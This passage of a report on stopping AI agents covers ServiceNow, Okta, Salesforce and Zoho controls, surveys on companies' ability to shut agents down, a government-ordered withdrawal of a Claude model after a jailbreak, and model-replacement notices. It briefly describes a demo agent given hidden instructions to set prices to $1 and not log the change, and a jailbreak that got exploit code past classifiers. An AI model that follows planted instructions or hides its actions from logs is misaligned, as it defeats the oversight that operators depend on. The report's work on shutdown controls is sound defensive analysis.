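The emails go to the people who created the trigger and the associated agents or workflows, who may have changed jobs since. The third email could also mislead them, because ServiceNow gives its subject line as "Trigger inactive", apparently in both modes, although the trigger is still running in warn-only mode.

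To restore the agent after an automatic stop, somebody has to re-enable the trigger. This restarts the count from the first day, so the loop can continue for another three days if nobody has corrected the trigger's conditions. In enforce mode, the kill switch also disables records linked to the trigger, so whoever re-enables the trigger should check that those records are active again.

This control limits waste rather than harm. An agent never reaches the threshold if it closes a thousand tickets wrongly but handles each only once, or if it loops endlessly on 24 tickets. The kill switch is slow even for the fault it was designed for, because ServiceNow checks the activity only once a day. An insurer could get a faster stop by lowering the thresholds and shortening the period, but it would then risk disabling triggers that start often for good reason.

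ServiceNow has also used the term "kill switch" for a second, much more ambitious control in AI Control Tower, its product for overseeing a company's AI. At ServiceNow's conference in May 2026, executive Amit Zavery demonstrated it on a simulated agent that had received hidden instructions to set shipping prices to $1 and not log the change. Fortune (2026) reported that one button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across every system it had accessed and opened a top-priority security incident. ServiceNow wants the control to work on other companies' platforms too, a goal Techzine called "ambitious and technically very challenging".

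The Letter Two (2026) reported that ServiceNow planned to make the Control Tower improvements generally available in August 2026. The insurer should test the button before relying on it, because a stage demonstration with a prepared agent doesn't show how the button works in a company with hundreds of connected systems.

### Stopping a ServiceNow agent by hand

For most faults, the insurer would have to stop its ServiceNow agent manually. Switching the agent off prevents new runs but may not stop current work, so the steps for preventing new runs and stopping current work are separate.

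1. **Cancel the current work.** A side panel on the support ticket lists the workflows that are running. An employee can cancel one from the menu on its card, without an administrator's role. If the work is stuck, an administrator can cancel it in the table sn_aia_execution_plan, where its state is "In Progress".
2. **Switch the agent off.** In AI Agent Studio, the administrator opens the agent under Create and Manage, goes to Define Availability and turns off its status.
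3. **Switch off each trigger** on the agent's Triggers tab.
4. **Check the version records.** The table sn_aia_version lists the versions of each agent and their states. No version of the stopped agent should still be active.
5. **Try to start the agent,** for example by updating a test ticket.

Two customers have reported problems that only the table in the fourth step would settle. In *How to deactivate AI Agent*, on ServiceNow's community forum, Balakrishna_ABK described turning an agent off in the studio and saving the change, then finding the agent still active. Another user replied that the studio doesn't always pass the change on to the running version. The suggested remedy was to open the version table, change the state to "Withdrawn", and then switch off the trigger separately.

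In the second report, *I Want to Deactiave Version from AI agent studio*, a customer found two versions of an agent's instructions active at the same time after moving updates between systems. The option to deactivate the older version was greyed out.

Two forum posts don't show how common the problem is, and the explanation came from another user. But checking the table takes a minute, and an administrator who checks only the studio screen could report that an agent has stopped when it hasn't.

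### Revoking the agent's credentials

If the platform's own controls fail, or the vendor is slow to respond, the insurer can still make the agent less dangerous by revoking the credentials it uses to access other systems. The insurer controls many of these credentials itself, often through a separate company's sign-in service.

Okta sells such a service, and its product for AI agents shows how much work a "kill switch" can involve. Okta tells administrators to disable three separate records:

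1. the AI agent record, which represents the agent in Okta
2. the linked application, through which the agent signs in
3. the authorization server, which issues the agent's tokens

Once all three are off, the agent can't get new tokens. Existing tokens stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them, so revocation is a fourth step, and in an emergency it may be the most urgent one. The insurer should also find out whether other applications use the same authorization server, because disabling it could interrupt them. A separate server for each high-risk agent would avoid this.

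None of these steps happens automatically. Okta advises customers who need to react quickly to set up alerts in their security monitoring software and to keep written instructions for the person who responds. It plans automatic triggers but has not released any.

As with Microsoft's identity controls, revocation leaves other access intact, such as a password or key stored in the agent's settings. Wondrasek (2026), in *The 35% Problem*, warns about agents that start other agents. If the insurer stops only the first one, the others may keep running with their own credentials. He also notes that revoking credentials doesn't end work in progress.

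Salesforce customers can restrict many agents by changing the agents' permissions. According to Salesforce's guide, service agents, which talk to a company's customers, work under a dedicated user account whose permissions determine what they can do. The insurer could remove the permission to change policy records and leave the chat running. Agents that help employees inside Salesforce are harder to restrict this way because they use the permissions of whoever is signed in.

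### Stop options across 30 products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is the broadest comparison of agent products. The researchers examined 30 widely used products, 13 of them enterprise platforms, and found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20. Four products that can act on their own, three of them enterprise platforms, had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The researchers also found that some enterprise platforms offer only a way to stop all agents at once or to withdraw the deployment.

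The researchers chose 30 products from 95 candidates and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. They did not test the products, so the count of 20 includes any product whose documented stop button works badly. The other products may have controls that their makers describe only to paying customers. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The information goes up to 31 December 2025, so it predates ServiceNow's 2026 documentation of its automatic kill switch.

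Stopping every agent at once can cause permanent loss. Zoho, which makes business software, lets customers deactivate one agent and move it back to draft. But Zoho's *Managing Agents* warns that disabling the whole agent portal permanently deletes all active agents in the customer's sales system, along with their settings and triggers. Disabling the portal also stops work in progress immediately, so an administrator in a hurry might mistake it for an emergency switch.

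Some products have no obvious off switch for a single agent. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, tells customers to deactivate an AI agent by deselecting the channels it works on. If an administrator misses a channel, the agent remains available there.

### How many companies can stop their agents?

The surveys behind two figures often repeated in articles about AI agents did not test whether organisations could stop an agent that misbehaves. One figure is that 35% of organisations can't, and the other is that 60% can't.

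Writer, which sells an AI agent platform, reported in a press release that 35% of the executives it surveyed "aren't very confident" they could "pull the plug" on an agent that was causing financial or reputational damage. Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 other employees in the United States and Europe between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Writer benefits from worries about uncontrolled agents, and an executive may lack confidence simply because the IT department is responsible for stopping them.

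The wording became stronger as others repeated the figure. Writer's blog post *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* says the executives "couldn't immediately" stop an agent. Wondrasek's article says 35% of organisations "cannot shut down" a rogue agent, and it gives different dates for the survey, April and May 2026. The full report's page, Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), says 23% of executives "can't stop a rogue agent". That figure may come from a different question or a narrower group of answers, but the page doesn't explain the difference.

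The 60% figure comes from Kiteworks, which sells data security products. For its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), 225 security, IT and risk leaders answered questions about their controls, and 60% had no kill switch in place. Kiteworks takes this to mean that they can't quickly stop a misbehaving agent. All the organisations had agents in their plans, but only a third had or planned agents that carry out whole workflows on their own, so some of the 60% probably had no such agent to stop.

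Kiteworks surveyed 459 people in the second quarter of 2026 and reported that the gap had widened. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) gives the share without a kill switch as 70% in some places and 79% in another. According to a note, the survey counted a "formal documented capability" to stop an agent and measured automatic termination separately. That distinction may explain the two figures. By the formal definition, an insurer might have no kill switch if it had never written the procedure down, even if its administrators could deactivate an agent in a minute. The two surveys also had different respondents, so the rise from 60% to 70% or more isn't good evidence that companies have got worse at stopping agents.

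In the same survey, 23% of organisations with AI in live use had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. This figure is also self-reported and from a vendor, but it is more useful than the better-known result because a company can readily check whether it has run such a test, and run one if it hasn't.

### The controls compared

| Control | Reach | Speed | Trigger | Required role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
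| Agentforce deactivation | One agent, for all its users; effect on open chats uncertain | Not specified | A person | "Manage AI Agents" plus permissions for the agent type, or "Customize Application" |
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | One agent's requests to model proxies that have the policy | Immediate, after a person's review | A person, usually after an automatic flag | API Manager permissions, including editing configurations and managing alerts |
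| ServiceNow automatic kill switch | One trigger | Third day of excessive starts, by default | A daily automatic check, in enforce mode only | Administrator, to change the mode |
| ServiceNow manual stop | One agent's new runs; current work needs separate cancellation | Depends on how quickly staff complete the steps | A person | Administrator; none for cancelling a workflow from the side panel |
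| Okta credential revocation | Systems that accept the agent's Okta tokens | New tokens stop once all three records are off; old ones last until expiry or revocation | A person | Okta administrator |

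## When the vendor or model developer switches an agent off

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for all customers worldwide, less than five hours after receiving a US government order. Customers began regaining access 19 days later, with stricter safeguards. In the meantime, agents that depended on the model failed or had to run on another one. Agents built in Copilot Studio or Agentforce probably kept working, because neither platform appears to have offered Fable 5 at the time.

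Vendors also stop services for their own reasons. Salesforce has disconnected another company's AI chat agent because of a security threat, Microsoft has withdrawn services from a customer over alleged misuse, and Anthropic has cut off a company that its rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy.

### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

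Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon took its report to administration officials on Thursday evening. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

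| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the written directive |
| 8:50 pm | Claude's status page reports the suspension |
| 9:01 pm | A user in the United States still has access |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud company, AWS, tells its customers |
| 9:59 pm | The same user's requests begin to fail |

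Axios reported the 1 pm call, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the directive. Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the status notice. The best evidence for the cut-off is in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering.

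Anyone watching the status page therefore had about 70 minutes' warning, although the notice described the suspension as already done. For the Dutch insurer, the notice would have appeared at 2:50 on Saturday morning. Anthropic knew after the government's call at 1 pm that it might have to withdraw the model, but customers had no official word until that evening.

### Why Anthropic cut off every customer

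The directive barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users, though the directive had not ordered a worldwide shutdown.

Blocking all traffic from abroad would not have been enough, because an internet address shows roughly where a computer is but not its user's citizenship. A French engineer in Chicago could still have used the model.

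Users are harder to identify when they reach the model through a business customer, because the customer's software usually sends requests under a company account. The model developer can see which company sent a request but not which employee or client is behind it. An American insurer that runs a claims agent on Fable 5, for example, might not know its own policyholders' nationalities.

A narrower approach became possible two weeks later, on 26 June, when the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Checking a list of named organisations is much easier than checking every user of a public service. However, this approach required the government's agreement and would not have helped a company in the Netherlands.

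McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, says the case made a lasting legal change by formally confirming that the US "deemed export" rule covers models offered over the internet. Under that rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. McCann may overstate what one directive to one company established, especially as the government lifted it after 18 days. The directive does show that the government was prepared to use export controls in this way.

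### What happened on each platform

Anthropic could disable the model directly on its own services. For Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to models from several developers, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions," according to the AWS notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS said in the same notice that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, would continue to work.

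A customer could easily have missed this notice. IsDown's copy lists the incident under AWS's Northern Virginia region and rates it "minor", and Pulsetic's copy of the Claude notice has the same rating. An IT department that follows only its own European region, or filters out minor incidents, might have learned of the withdrawal only when an agent failed.

In its documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, AWS gives 9 June 2027 as the model's earliest end-of-life date and promises a legacy period of at least six months. Such dates help customers plan for an ordinary retirement, but did not protect them against a sudden withdrawal.

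Fable 5 became unavailable in every version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, including the cloud agent that works on code by itself. GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement on 12 June, naming the Claude models that were still available and apologising. GitHub had left Fable 5 off by default for companies, so the only business customers who would have noticed were those whose administrator had switched it on during the previous three days.

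Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud had both offered Fable 5 since 9 June. Microsoft had also made it available in Foundry Agent Service, where companies build and run agents, so some customers' agents may have depended on it. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (State of AI, 2026) reported that Microsoft's services lost the model in the same way as AWS.

Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published a notice for these customers like the one from AWS. In August, Microsoft's launch announcement for Foundry still did not mention the suspension. In July, Google's announcement, *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), did not mention it either. The companies may have written to customers privately, but someone who checked only the launch pages would have seen the model on sale while no one could use it.

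Other Claude models in Foundry kept working. On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry was generally available. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) noted the contrast.

Fable 5 was only a preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft described it as meant for evaluation, not production use. The notice reproduced by itelio lists Copilot Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks, and a limited private preview in Excel and PowerPoint. Three days after the withdrawal, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft had still not confirmed a permanent removal across the product. The site advised administrators who couldn't find Fable 5 to check licences, sign-ins and browser cookies. None of these checks would have helped if Anthropic had withdrawn the model, so administrators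 who had received no notice could have wasted time on them.

Some customers bought access through another company, such as Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects software to models from many developers. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that the company did not know "if or when" access would return.

### Errors and substitute models

Accounts differ on whether requests moved to another model automatically. The State of AI reported that running sessions failed while new requests "quietly fell back" to Opus 4.8. But Willison's log shows that his request through Anthropic's API was not redirected. It returned error 404 with an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

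Both accounts could be true if some applications switched models and the API did not. Willison's log is stronger evidence because it is first-hand, and the API is closer to how a company's own agent would call the model. An agent without instructions for handling this error would have stopped.

Moving to Opus 4.8 did not always allow work to continue. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that was going well on Fable 5 but stopped "in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. This is one user's experience, but it illustrates how a substitute model may answer every request and still do the job badly.

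In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when access ended and which substitute model they used, if any. These records would let the insurer find and recheck the claims that a substitute had decided. The firm also recommended checking whether a vendor could still send requests to a suspended model unless the customer prevented it.

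### Copilot Studio and Agentforce

The insurer's claims agent in Copilot Studio would probably have continued as before, because Microsoft's notice about Fable 5 does not list Copilot Studio among the products that offered the model. A later model, Fable 5.1, became available in Copilot Studio in September, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 model now available in Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft never publicly confirmed that Copilot Studio agents were unaffected by the June withdrawal, so this conclusion is an inference from where the company said Fable 5 was available.

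Agentforce also seems to have been unaffected. Salesforce developers did use Fable 5, but as a tool for building software. Salesforce Ben, a website for people who work with Salesforce, described how Tim Combridge used Fable 5 to build a Flow, an automated sequence of steps in Salesforce, which worked the first time he deployed it. A developer who lost access to Fable 5 would have had to build the next Flow another way, but the finished one did not need the model to run.

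Customers could have created exceptions themselves, by connecting their own model account to Agentforce or by giving an agent on either platform a tool that calls an outside model. If such a connection led to Fable 5, it would have failed even though the platform was working normally. A company's agents can therefore depend on models that the platform doesn't list among its own.

A similar order covering every Claude model would affect the claims agent too. Microsoft might move the agent to another developer's model, or the agent might fail.

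### How access returned

Access returned first to those the US government had approved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a 26 June letter about Mythos 5 that the talks with Anthropic had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June.

On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed the same day that the model was working on AWS again. GitHub also announced the model's return on 1 July, in a post that traeai (2026) reproduced.

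| Platform | What customers learned from public notices | Return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Statement and status notice on the evening of 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS notice at 9:26 pm Eastern on 12 June | Working by 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | Note dated 12 June | 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | No public notice known | After Anthropic's own services; exact date unclear |
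| Google Cloud | No public notice known | After Anthropic's own services; exact date unclear |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (preview) | No confirmation of a product-wide removal by 15 June | Unclear |

The restored service included a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said that when the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

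Companies that had built their own agents also had to check how their software handled refusals. Claude Marketplaces, a site about tools for Claude, said that Anthropic's code libraries for several programming languages could handle this fallback, but software that called the API directly had to handle refusals itself. An agent that worked on 11 June could therefore stall on 1 July over a request that the old classifier would have allowed. McCann warned developers to expect more requests to go to Opus 4.8 and noted that Anthropic had given no date for reducing the false alarms.

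Anthropic also changed who had to pay extra for Fable 5. Subscribers on several plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and would then need usage credits. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended the date to 12 July after complaints. Standard Enterprise seats included no Fable 5 allowance, so a company without credits could have found the model unavailable and assumed that the government's order was still in force.

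### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the government's case. He said that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, and that if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's cyber capabilities would get them. *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes him defending the order as appropriate and responsible. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

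Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. According to The State of AI, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei had declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed nothing special. On 12 June it said that the government had provided only verbal evidence and that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. It later tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that almost no developer could release a new model under that standard.

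Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

Anthropic and Sacks were partly judging different risks. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, which was little by the public evidence, while Sacks worried about what a better one might produce. Anthropic could not rule out that risk, and had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of this jailbreak better than it supports any general assurance about future jailbreaks.

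Anthropic's complaint about the procedure is stronger. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A phone call with a 90-minute deadline and a letter without details fell far short of that standard. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

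Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some of the order's critics in the industry saw it as punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

Customers had even less say than Anthropic, which could negotiate with the government. The Dutch insurer would have had no part in those talks, even though the order targeted people like its staff. Nadia Kadhim, who heads the European non-profit Aithos, told Willing that essential services could stop "without proper notice, the right to information or the right to appeal".

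The damage was probably smaller than some reports implied. McCann wrote that businesses in Europe and Asia had been locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days with no recourse. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the order, several platforms offered it only to customers who opted in, and older Claude models still worked. The same order a year after release would have affected far more finished agents.

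### A security threat: Salesforce and Drift

Salesforce's response to the 2025 Drift attack is a good example of a stop that protected customers. Drift was an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to their Salesforce data, and it used access tokens to reach that data.

Between 8 and 18 August, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce tenants, according to Google's threat intelligence team. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Google's researchers later estimated that the attack might have affected more than 700 organisations.

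Salesforce went further on 28 August and disabled its connections with all Salesloft products. It restored most of them on 7 September but kept Drift disconnected. Companies that used Salesloft's other products lost those connections for about ten days because of a problem in Drift.

In November 2025 Salesforce responded the same way to unusual activity involving apps from Gainsight, which makes customer management software. It revoked the apps' tokens for all customers while it investigated.

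### Alleged misuse: Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

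Microsoft took about six weeks to act, and it stopped only particular services to one unit. It continued to provide other services to the ministry, including cybersecurity. Smith said the company had relied on its own business records for the review and had not looked at the customer's content. That protects privacy, but a vendor may then have to judge misuse on incomplete evidence.

The customer in this case was a state body, and newspapers had already reported the accusation. An ordinary company that a vendor suspects of misuse might get a much faster decision and a much shorter explanation, depending on its contract.

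### A commercial dispute: Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf made a coding tool that offered users a choice of models. Like Salesforce or Microsoft, it relied on a model developer to serve its own customers. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to look for capacity elsewhere and restrict its users' access in the meantime.

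News organisations had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. In July another company, Cognition, bought it and announced that Windsurf again had full access to Claude. The change of owner ended an interruption that Windsurf's users had done nothing to cause.

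### Can a developer disable a model that a customer already runs?

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over this question in early 2026. Anthropic wanted its military contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "any lawful purpose". In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required the military to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work. Anthropic challenged the decision in federal court.

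Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic denied that it could do either. In a sworn statement, its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that the company had no remote kill switch for the military's copy and that its staff could not log in to the military's systems to change it.

Three months later, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. It disabled the model on its own services but had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock, which is consistent with what he said. Anthropic's power over a copy depends on who operates the computers and whether that operator will cooperate. Most companies that rent an agent platform have no separate copy of the model, so they lack the protection that Anthropic described for the military.

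### The cases compared

| Case | Notice | Reach | Reason given | Customer's route of appeal | Time to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (government order) | About 70 minutes from the status notice | All users worldwide | National security; few details at first | None; Anthropic negotiated with the government | 19 days on Anthropic's services |
| Drift (security threat) | None known before the tokens stopped working | Every company that had connected Drift to Salesforce; later all Salesloft connections | Theft of data with stolen tokens | None known | About ten days for other Salesloft products; Drift stayed disconnected |
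| Israeli military unit (alleged misuse) | About six weeks of public review | Certain services for one unit | Breach of the ban on mass surveillance | No formal route announced | No restoration announced |
| Windsurf (commercial dispute) | Less than five days | One company and its users | Reported sale to a rival; limited capacity | Private negotiation | About six weeks, after a change of owner |

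Customers got the least notice of the most urgent stops. That is reasonable during an attack, because a warning to customers could also reach the attackers. That justification does not apply to Windsurf, where Anthropic could have allowed more time without endangering anyone.

The customer's conduct mattered in only one of the four cases. A company can follow every rule and still lose a service because of a flaw in someone else's product, a government's decision or a planned takeover. Customers therefore have to rely on the suspension terms in their contracts and on having a second model ready.

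### Why customers may want their vendor to have this power

A platform vendor can see patterns across thousands of tenants that no single customer can. In the Drift attack, each company had only its own logs, where activity using the stolen tokens looked like it came from an app the company had approved. Salesforce and Salesloft could cut the connection for all of them at once, including companies that hadn't noticed anything. If they had only sent a warning, each customer would have remained exposed until an administrator acted on it.

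Even so, the revocation came two days after the last theft in the period Google described. It blocked further theft but could not recover the stolen data. Vendors that want credit for protecting their customers also have to detect attacks early.

A vendor can also stop a customer that is itself causing harm, whose victims can't reach the controls.

The main argument against giving vendors this power is that they have limited knowledge of the work they interrupt, which might be a payment for a family's emergency accommodation after a fire. A mistaken stop mostly harms the customer and the people who depend on that customer, so the vendor has less reason than they do to keep the stop short or narrow.

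How narrowly a vendor can cut off access depends largely on the controls it has already built. Microsoft could disable particular services for one unit because its systems already kept them separate. Anthropic had no way to separate the users covered by the June order from everyone else, so American customers lost a model that the order still allowed most of them to use.

For the Dutch insurer, whether an immediate shutdown is worth the disruption depends on the threat. If thieves were using its agent's stolen token to copy policyholders' medical records overnight, the insurer would want Microsoft to stop the agent at once, without waiting for the insurer's staff to respond, because a day of unpaid plumbers' bills would do much less harm than the theft.

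## When the model under an agent is replaced

When a platform vendor replaces an agent's model, the agent keeps running but its decisions can change. Customers had about 30 days' notice of some recent changes, about two days' notice of another, and apparently no notice of one other. Some customers could choose a different model and postpone the change. Others could only refuse a new supplier or could do nothing about the change, and some did not know about it.

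| Change | Dates | Notice | What the customer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in Copilot Studio | 1 May to 30 May 2026 | 29 days, or 60 with the deferral | Test, choose another model, postpone once |
| New model for Atlassian's Rovo agents | 16 March to 31 March 2026, later 14 April | 15 days, later 29 | Test, and switch back until the deadline |
| Anthropic's models on by default in Microsoft's products, outside the EU, EFTA and UK | 8 December 2025 to 7 January 2026 | 30 days | Opt out |
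| OpenAI-operated models on by default in Microsoft's products | 9 July to 24 July 2026 | 15 days | Opt out |
| Microsoft 365 declarative agents to GPT-5.2 | 13 March to about 15 March 2026 | About 2 days | Watch |
| Microsoft's own model for some Excel requests | In use by July 2026 | None known | Nothing, until the press reported it |

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Copilot Studio

Suppose the Dutch insurer's claims agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in spring 2026. Microsoft opened a test window on 30 April, according to the notice that itelio reproduced. The site cloudscout.one, which tracks such notices, first recorded it on 1 May. During the window the insurer could test the agent on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or another supported model, and switch once the results were satisfactory. On 30 May Microsoft began moving the remaining agents to Sonnet 4.6 in phases. A customer that needed longer could defer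 the replacement once and keep Sonnet 4.5 until 30 June.

To get the deferral, somebody had to turn on "Continue using retired models" before 30 May. According to Microsoft, this setting is on each agent's Settings page, so a company with 40 agents may have to change it 40 times. Makers can then switch an agent between the old and new models during the 30 days to compare them. The setting also applies to future upgrades until somebody turns it off, so the insurer can turn it on now for its important agents rather than having to remember it when the next notice arrives.

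Customers may have little time to use a model before they must test its successor. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists Sonnet 4.5 as generally available in March 2026, so customers could use it in production for at most three months before its retirement. An insurer that finished testing the model in April would have had to start testing its successor in May.

Microsoft's documentation was also out of date. As of 15 June, 16 days after Sonnet 4.5 was retired, the table of models there still listed it as generally available. The dropdown list in the agent itself is a better guide, and Microsoft recommends it in its instructions for retired models.

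The same documentation lists GPT-4.1 as Copilot Studio's default and fallback model in June 2026. It replaced GPT-4o in October 2025 for everyone except US government customers. The insurer could therefore test its fallback model one year and have a different one the next, even if nobody at the company had changed the agent.

Platforms may retire the same model on different dates, even when one company owns them. On 31 July GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, gave 32 days' notice that Sonnet 4.5 would leave GitHub Copilot on 1 September, 94 days after Microsoft retired it in Copilot Studio. Sonnet 4.6, the replacement in Copilot Studio, was to leave GitHub Copilot that day too, except for individual subscribers with annual plans. An insurer that uses several platforms needs to know the retirement date on each, because the model developer's date may be later than all of them.

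### Atlassian's Rovo agents

Atlassian, which makes the project software Jira and Confluence, gave customers a similar choice in March 2026 but less time to make it. On 16 March it announced in *Rovo Agents are getting a new backend LLM model* that existing agents would move to a new model after 31 March. Until then, customers could switch each agent between the old and new models, or copy it and test the copy. They could not choose a third model. On 26 March Atlassian extended the deadline to 14 April.

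The announcement told customers to expect "Nothing visible" and did not name the new model. One customer replied that their company was not allowed to use certain models and would have to disable the AI unless it got more details. An Atlassian employee then identified the model as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It appeared as "gemini-3-flash-preview" in error messages that customers later posted.

Over the next two weeks, customers reported agents that failed with errors, ignored attached files or broke strict rules about what kind of work item to create. Atlassian released a fix for one of the errors and was still working on the attachment problem at the end of March.

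People without problems had little reason to post, so the thread doesn't show how many agents broke. One customer's report is still good evidence that the new model caused that customer's problem, because the agent ignored attachments with the new model switched on and read them correctly with it switched off. Another customer had already deleted the agent that used the old model. The insurer should keep the old version until it finishes its tests, even if the new one looks fine on the first day.

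### Opting out of a new supplier

Customers had 15 days to refuse the OpenAI-run models, from Microsoft's announcement on 9 July 2026 until the setting turned on automatically on 24 July. To prevent this, an administrator had to open the Copilot settings in the Microsoft 365 admin center, find the page for AI subprocessors, and choose "No users" or limit access to certain groups. Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* (2026) notes that Microsoft would change the setting only if no administrator had already set it.

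Microsoft changed the notice during those 15 days. The 9 July version presented GPT-5.6 as the first of the new OpenAI-run models. On 14 July, with ten days left, Microsoft added that GPT-5.6 would also be available from its own infrastructure. A customer who read only the first version might have thought that opting out meant giving up the model.

Customers who subscribe to updates to Microsoft's subprocessor list may have known earlier, because Microsoft added OpenAI in June, according to *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026). Microsoft had given twice as much notice for Anthropic's models. It showed administrators the setting on 8 December 2025 and turned the models on by default on 7 January 2026, except in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK.

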